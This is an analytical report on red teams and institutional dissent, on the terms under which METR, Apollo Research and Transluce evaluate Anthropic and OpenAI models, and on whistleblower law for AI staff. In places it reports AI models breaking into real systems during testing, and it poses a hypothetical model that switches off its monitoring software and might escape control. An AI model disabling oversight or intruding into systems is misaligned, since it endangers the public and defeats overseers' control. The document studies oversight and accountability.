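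The Board also listed the ways red teams fail. Some don't take the job seriously, some are captured by the bureaucracy, and some are so far from the decision that nobody listens to them. A team may have too little contact with the people whose plan it is attacking, who then see it as just another uninvolved critic. A team that leaks its findings loses the trust of the people it was supposed to advise. Moving a team further from management protects it from capture but makes it easier to ignore.

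Micah Zenko, a national security researcher, interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team* (2015). His first condition for a red team's success is that the boss wants the team and will listen to bad news. He also thinks a team should be close enough to the organization to understand it and separate enough to criticize it.

One of his cases shows what happens when someone else controls the scope. In 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, and early in the game his forces destroyed much of the American fleet. The controllers restored the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command partway through. The organizers had a reasonable explanation for restarting, because thousands of real troops were waiting to practice a landing that required a fleet.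 But Van Riper objected that the game's outcome was now largely scripted, and a game like that can't show that the American plan worked.

In another case, nobody had to respond to a red team's findings. The FAA created the team to test airport security after the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988. Its members repeatedly found serious weaknesses in the years before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, complained afterwards that the agency had done little about them. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, reported in 2003 that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and that this had endangered the public. The team had the access, skill and mandate to find faults, but it could not make managers fix them or explain why they hadn't. Dzakovic also said that his employers later gave him menial work,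 so having official permission to criticize did not make him feel safe.

### Israel's challenge unit

Israeli military intelligence failed to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles, and they explained away the troops massing near the front. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, wanted the government to hear more than one intelligence assessment. Military intelligence then set up a small review department to argue against its own prevailing view. Israelis call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite seems likely".

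Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of research in military intelligence, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its officers were experienced and known for unconventional thinking. Their memos went straight to the head of military intelligence and the country's main decision makers. They also wrote papers about dangerous changes that the rest of the defense establishment thought unlikely. The unit therefore did well on scope and on who received its findings. But the organization it criticized appointed and paid its staff, and nobody seems to have had a duty to answer its papers.

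On October 7, 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli press accounts say that the unit's head had circulated written warnings that September, questioning the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm. The warnings do not appear to be public. As the press describes them, they challenged the general assessment but did not predict the date, scale or method of the attack. The accounts deserve some caution because they came out after the attack, when everyone involved had a reputation to defend. The military did not reinforce the border in time. Its own inquiry, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had misread Hamas's intentions for years.

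A much more specific warning came from outside the unit. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year before it happened. In July 2023 a signals intelligence analyst wrote that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. She was an authentic dissenter doing her ordinary job, and the existence of an official unit for contrary opinions did not help her. The unit would have helped more if it had been required to take up warnings that commanders had rejected, with a right to a written reply.

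### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have used outside testers for several years. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its account of its external testing. These arrangements mostly examined what a model could do shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A test of the finished model misses any harm done during internal use and reveals nothing about the company's monitoring or its response to warning signs. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behavior and sells this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in supports the conclusion, because the models involved were still inside OpenAI's own test environment.

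In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic began with METR in October. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

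OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organization's conditions in detail. The table compares those conditions with METR's terms at Anthropic.

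| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and money | Six staff; no payment for its first assessment, but free use of models | Six staff for four months; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Six weeks; no payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each person |
| Scope | First assessment: how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
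| Access | Internal tools and data; about 15 staff interviews in the first assessment | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records |
| Who gets the findings | The public, after redaction | The public, in two reports | The public, after redaction; a board committee gets everything |
| Limits on publishing | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unflattering | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on models used only internally |

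METR's terms are the best of the three on access and publication. Boero (2026) emphasized in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. Transluce has the best arrangement for getting its findings to someone with power. Its complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can complain directly to that committee if OpenAI's staff and executives don't resolve a dispute about access or redactions.

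Transluce also has the most worrying restriction. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish its findings about that model, so the public won't learn of any bad behavior that is reported to the board committee. This is worrying because the models that frightened the insiders who spoke to Axios in November were unreleased.

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.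 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the program is a voluntary pilot and welcomes it, but insists that it does not keep Altman's promise.

The assessors also have different roles. METR will look for misbehavior that OpenAI's tests missed, setting its own priorities within one very large training run that OpenAI has selected. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favor, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's work is therefore better seen as skilled help than as an independent check.

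None of the public terms appears to oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to answer a finding in writing. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, ask for time to fix problems before they are made public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security weakness that an attacker could use, but it would be more useful if the company also had to say, when the delay ends, whether it had fixed the problem.

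### What METR found and what readers could see

METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how the terms work in practice. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on October 20 and covered the risk that Anthropic's models would act against people's intentions in important settings. The reviewers worked under older and weaker terms. They used only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

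The review was nevertheless severe. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples missing from the public version.

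For the second piece of work, METR used the new access to place staff equal to about two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly double its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

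So METR had nothing redacted when Anthropic had a veto, but had to withhold most of its best evidence when Anthropic had none, probably because the second team had seen far more sensitive material. Deeper access gives an evaluator better grounds for its opinion but can leave the public with less evidence to check. This makes the right to disclose whether redactions were made, and whether they mattered, very important. METR used that right and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

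When a company can veto outside reviews, the absence of known vetoes is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Readers can see the reviews that Anthropic allowed, but if a company blocked one, they might never learn that it existed.

### How a second expert reader helps a dissenter

An employee who objects to a launch usually has to persuade people who also judge her work. Suppose an engineer is worried because her monitoring software missed three of 20 staged attacks, but her manager thinks this is good enough. If an outside evaluator reads the same results and is just as worried, the objection no longer depends on the engineer's reputation. The manager doesn't write the evaluator's performance review, and can't plausibly explain away the evaluator's opinion by calling the engineer difficult. The engineer may not even need to raise the objection again herself.

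For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic gave the outside evaluator METR the full report, answers from key employees, and an unredacted draft of an internal critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. For a 2026 review, METR again drew on a draft internal review, along with five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Managers will find it harder to quietly soften internal criticism once an outsider has the draft. The Thiokol engineers' warning was softened in this way as it moved up through NASA.

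An outside reader can also compare a company's private statements with its public ones. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR could read. It gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public sentence was defensible but left out most of the doubt. An employee who had pointed this out alone might have seemed pedantic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for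 this danger.

Evaluators catch plain mistakes too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff to argue that its model could not yet automate research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's case alone. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. Good evaluators judge an argument separately from its conclusion. This matters for dissenters, who can be right that a safety argument is bad even when the model turns out to be safe.

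Preparing records for an outside evaluator can expose problems that an internal search missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting records to give METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

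METR has also tested the systems companies use to monitor their own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's in early 2026, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. According to METR's summaries, both exercises found weaknesses the companies had not known about. An engineer at either company who had been asking for more work on monitoring could cite the result. That use is an inference, and no public case appears to show that an evaluator's report protected an employee from punishment.

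### Where the protection fails

The evaluator has to hear from the dissenter first. METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. Suppose ten of the company's 5,000 or so employees know about a serious problem. If METR had picked its 15 people at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the ten would have been about

1 − (1 − 10/5,000)¹⁵ ≈ 3%.

METR would surely ask for the people who worked on the subject, but it can't ask for someone it has no reason to suspect knows anything. So worried employees need to be able to approach the evaluator themselves.

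Employees at OpenAI take a risk if they contact outside assessors. The company approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may talk to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI would presumably learn who had come forward and about what. The company points out that assessors can ask it to approve more people, which helps when they are looking for someone but does little for an employee who is afraid of being noticed.

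OpenAI also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule partly helps dissenters by pushing the evaluator to base its findings on records, which draws attention away from the person who pointed to them. It also stops an evaluator from printing one employee's mistaken impression as fact. But when the only evidence is what several people saw or heard, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say publicly that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing too often.

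OpenAI's disputed dismissal of Tomek Korbak, its contact for METR, gave careful employees another reason to tell evaluators as little as possible. Detailed rules on approved conversations make the employees they authorize less afraid to talk to evaluators, but probably make everyone else more afraid.

The evaluator also has something to lose, because a company can later withdraw the access it grants. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models and to private information. None of the companies could veto the final report, but each could leave silently at any point before approving its private information for release. METR wrote that it needs good working relationships with companies and that this affected its choices. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes left out unflattering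 claims that were neither fully defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

If companies can withdraw from an assessment without disclosure, the published report can be misleading even if everything in it is true. Suppose ten companies join an assessment, three of them have a serious problem, and two of those three withdraw when they see the draft. The published report covers eight companies, one of which has a serious problem, so readers see a rate of 12.5% when the true figure is 30%. METR's report covered four companies, and its terms would have allowed a fifth to join and withdraw without readers knowing.

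*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

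The point about authority is correct. A bank can't make its supervisors leave, so the comparison with bank supervisors is too generous to Anthropic. The point about social ties is harder to assess, because few people understand these systems well enough to review them, and most of those people know one another. Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive without any one company's help, although it accepts access and free use of models from several of them. Its reviews also don't read like those of a captured organization, which would probably not have told the public that a host's safety report was far from adequate.

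The stakes were fairly low when METR published those criticisms, because it agreed each time that the models were not yet very dangerous. An evaluator would be in a harder position if it thought a company should stop a profitable launch and expected to lose its access for saying so. Transluce will soon face a mild version of this. It hopes to begin a broader assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, after publishing its first report, and the two have not agreed on the details.

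Companies could fix several of these problems in the contract. They could promise access for a fixed period, say two years, whatever the evaluator concludes, and agree not to end the arrangement silently. Transluce has said it will publish which requests for access OpenAI granted or refused, and other evaluators could do the same. The most valuable change for dissenters would be a confidential way for any employee, approved or not, to bring a safety concern to an evaluator. The company would learn the substance only after the evaluator had checked it and removed anything that would identify the employee.

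## Legal protection for AI staff who report a danger

An outside evaluator can support an employee's warning, but if the company dismisses her for giving it, she needs a law that protects the warning to get her job back. Most US employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, unless the real reason is one the law forbids. A company's promise not to retaliate may add little protection. AIWI notes that such policies generally don't create enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so, and that standard employment contracts leave the decision to management.

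Most US whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but AI staff often worry about conduct that is legal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only for government employees. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the rest as a patchwork, in which federal laws for private-sector workers cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and most state laws cover only breaches of law.

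Suppose a researcher in San Francisco is testing an unreleased model, and the model switches off its monitoring software in three of 200 runs. Her company plans to let the model operate many internal systems next month. She thinks the model could escape the company's control and do enormous damage, but she can't say how likely that is. No rule forbids the plan, and her manager has heard her out and disagrees. Her legal protection depends on where she works, what her job is and whom she tells.

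### Digital Realty and people who report only internally

Paul Somers was a vice president of Digital Realty Trust, a property company, from 2010 to 2014. He lost his job after reporting possible violations of securities law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers (2018)*. He had reported them to senior managers but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law.

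The Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0. Covington's *In Digital Realty, the Supreme Court Hands the SEC a Big Loss* (2018) explains that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The Court also struck down an SEC rule that had extended the protection to internal reports. Jackson & Campbell's *Court Reads Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Law Narrowly, Excludes Internal Whistleblower* reports that a lower court had thought this reading would narrow the law "to the point of absurdity", but the justices applied Congress's definition of a whistleblower as written.

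After the ruling, some employees who report only internally are still protected. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor. But they must first complain to the Labor Department, normally within 180 days, and can recover only their lost pay, while Dodd-Frank offers double. Somers had not filed such a complaint. An employee with a securities complaint therefore has a good reason to tell the SEC before, or at the same time as, telling the boss, which is unwelcome to companies that want to hear about problems first.

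Sarbanes-Oxley has become more relevant to AI since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. The law may protect staff of listed companies with AI products if their disclosure involves fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. An employee who disclosed that Anthropic had misled investors about its safeguards might qualify. The researcher in the example doesn't claim that anyone misled investors, so neither law helps her.

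### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include deaths caused by a model that is out of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

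A covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
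- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends on the size of the possible disaster. The law sets no minimum probability, although the risk must be "foreseeable and material". A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths might therefore qualify even though the expected toll is ten, while a near-certainty of 40 deaths would not.

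The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so the law protects her even if she turns out to be wrong. She can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't explicitly protect her if she tells the press or a private evaluator such as METR. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, adds that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

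Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects anyone who tells a government agency or a suitable person at work about what they reasonably believe is a breach of law. SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids them from making materially false statements about those frameworks. Breaking such a framework can therefore be illegal, and any employee can report it under section 1102.5.

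Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. They must give anyone who uses it an update every month and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. AIWI noted that OpenAI's January 2026 policy did not mention the monthly updates, though OpenAI may provide them anyway.

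SB 53 lets an employee use the reporting channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but it bans retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. LawAI points out that someone who sincerely reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if her identity is exposed and her manager punishes her. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who sent a report.

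### Proving retaliation in California

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that her report was a contributing factor, though not necessarily the main one, in the company's action against her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons.

The second step helps employees. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway because of missed deadlines. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", but it would probably lose under SB 53, which requires clear and convincing evidence.

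An employee who reports a danger can ask the court for a temporary order while her case continues, for example to stop a dismissal. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the court must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. A temporary order may matter more than money, because an employee who returns to work two years after a model is released can't do much about it. If she wins the case, the court can also make the company pay her lawyers.

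The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, according to LawAI. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue. A lawsuit, a court order or bad publicity is more likely than the fine to deter a company of that size.

If the researcher's job is to assess dangerous behavior in models, she has a fairly good claim. SB 53 covers risks from developing a model as well as using it, so it applies even though this model is unreleased, and it lists evading control among those risks. Her claim is weaker on whether three bad runs out of 200 give her reasonable cause to believe in a catastrophic danger. She would be wise to write down how the failure could lead to a disaster, instead of reporting only that the model frightens her.

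If she works on making training cheaper and noticed the runs by chance, she is probably not a covered employee. LawAI thinks most staff whose work relates to safety are likely covered, but a court may have to decide which employees qualify. A contractor who did the same tests would probably have no protection, although AI companies often hire contractors to look for weaknesses in their models.

### The late changes to SB 53

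Earlier drafts of California's AI safety law covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that the bill came out of committee on August 29, 2025 with one amendment that weakened it, and had changed again by September 5. A spokesperson for state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said the changes followed talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

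Some early supporters were disappointed. An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. Wiener called the law a bold step to protect reports of danger even when nothing illegal has happened, but the newspaper found that federal laws for other industries had protected such reports for years. Federal railroad law, for instance, protects workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith.

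The criticism of who is covered is fair. But a covered employee with reasonable cause to foresee a catastrophe can report it beforehand, and is protected even if the prediction turns out to be wrong. The newspaper therefore goes too far when it reports that most harms must already have happened before an employee has protection. Most "critical safety incidents" involve actual harm, but the statute uses that term mainly to define whose job qualifies. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

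Congress could also pass a law that overrides SB 53. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

### New York's broader test

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates large AI developers. It leaves protecting staff to the state's existing whistleblower law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That law, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, covers employees, former employees and many individual contractors in every industry. It protects them when they report a breach of law or something they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

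The researcher would be better protected in New York. Her job title wouldn't matter, and she wouldn't need to foresee 50 casualties, since LawAI notes that the law covers significant harm to even one person. She could tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators and regulators. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger. She has already told her manager, so this requirement should not be an obstacle.

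The word "specific" may still be a problem when the harm is uncertain. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a federal appeals court interpreted almost the same phrase for government employees, and considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. Teresa Chambers, who ran the US Park Police, had warned that she had too few officers to keep people safe, and she could point to traffic accidents on a particular road. The researcher is warning of a plausible and very serious harm that could begin next month, but has no accident record to point to. New York's courts also don't have to follow the federal reading.

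### The European Union's directive and AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees and former staff, as well as colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. To qualify, the person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. If an employer later harms that person, it must prove that it had a justified reason other than the report.

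Staff can report to their employer or go directly to an authority. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool for people who work with those developers. They can stay anonymous and still exchange messages with officials. Job protection comes from the national laws that implement the EU whistleblower directive, not from the tool, so an employee in San Francisco could probably send a report but could not rely on a European court to reinstate her.

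Going public is a last resort. The directive protects someone who does so only in these circumstances:

- They have already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time, normally within three months.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or is unlikely to work, perhaps because the authority is colluding with the company.

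If the researcher worked in the EU, it is uncertain whether the directive would protect her, because it covers reports of breaches and her company has apparently not committed one. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a grave danger could itself be a breach. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. However, the AI Act exempts much research and testing before a model reaches the market, and it is unclear how far this exemption extends to heavy internal use.

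National law may offer broader protection. France also protects reports of a threat to the general interest, even without a breach. A researcher in Paris might therefore have a good claim where a colleague in another EU country would have a doubtful one.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the defense bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced a federal bill, S. 1792. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*. The Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business. They would be protected when reporting breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a "failure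 to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

Staff could report a danger to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and, if it had not decided within 180 days, could take the case to federal court, with a jury. If they won, they would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into private arbitration first.

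The most debatable words in the bill are "failure to appropriately respond". In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both a danger and a bad response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They wrote the analysis for AIWI, which supports the bill and wants it strengthened. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill also protects a report of conduct that the person "reasonably believes" meets the definition, so the company's response need not actually be inadequate. But the wording could still leave the first report of a new danger unprotected. When the researcher found the three bad runs, her company had not yet had a chance to respond. She is in a stronger position now that her manager has rejected the warning.

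Gitau and colleagues list other gaps. The bill would not protect outside evaluators whose organizations have only a partnership with the developer, or people who go public after other channels fail. It would not cover breaches of state AI laws. It also would not address threats to an employee's visa, which could frighten a foreign researcher more than losing pay.

The bill's double pay may also fail to cover lost shares. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and $900,000 in shares that she receives only while she stays. If she loses her job for a year and the court counts only salary, she would receive $600,000, half of what she lost. Gitau and colleagues call the case law on such shares unsettled. The bill's separate compensation might make up the difference, but she could not count on it when deciding whether to report a danger.

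In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Because Congress passes a defense bill every year, the amendment had a better chance than a bill waiting in committee. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares. In November, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that Congress was expected to take up the final bill before the new members arrive in January.

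A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act has its own whistleblower section, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's proposal stronger. As of early December 2026, none of these proposals appears to have become law. S. 1792 will expire if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### Whether such laws work in other industries

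Sarbanes-Oxley is a discouraging precedent. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied the law's first three years and found that employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. Many lost on technical points, such as missing a deadline or working for an employer the law did not cover. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who helped write the provision, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company (cited by Gitau and colleagues). Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover such subsidiaries.

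These figures leave out people who settled and can't show how often the law deterred managers from retaliating. Some of the losing claims were surely weak. But the figures suggest that the definition of a covered person deserves as much attention as the remedies, which makes California's phrase "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" a concern.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales looked at 216 alleged frauds in large American companies for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Among the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% elsewhere. The economists attribute this difference to financial rewards. Health care companies often defraud the government, and the False Claims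 Act pays whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers.

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers whistleblowers a reward. A reward for preventing a disaster would be hard to design because there is no stolen money to recover and share. A legislature could pay a fixed sum when an agency confirms a danger, but this might also attract speculative reports.

Protection also does little good if the agency that receives a warning can't act on it, as happened after David Lochridge reported OceanGate's submersible. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger when nobody has broken the law. The researcher could therefore keep her job, but the company could still go ahead despite her warning. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual report on warnings from covered employees, which should at least show whether anyone is using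 the law.

### Trade secrets, security and bad-faith claims

Employers have reasonable objections to broad protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualify, the number who might use the law unfairly "goes really high". He said his group took seriously companies' wish to protect trade secrets and avoid being dragged into disputes by whistleblowers.

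A report about a dangerous model may well contain trade secrets, and a state office is probably easier to hack than a leading AI company. SB 53 partly addresses this risk by exempting employees' reports from public records requests and requiring officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing the reports. Agencies could also reduce the risk by letting staff describe a problem first and hand over technical files only when an investigator asks.

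Trade-secret law has the same gap as most whistleblower laws. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The researcher suspects a danger, not a violation. SB 53 might stop her company from punishing her for the report, but it is unclear whether she would be safe from a federal trade-secret claim over the documents she attached. She should probably describe what the model did, leave out how it works, and see a lawyer before sending anything.

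Companies also fear that employees will report a danger to avoid a deserved dismissal. Some will probably succeed under California's burden of proof, because a company with a good reason but poor records may not meet the "clear and convincing" standard. Managers can reduce this risk by recording performance problems when they happen. Under SB 53, a temporary order doesn't prevent discipline for unrelated conduct.

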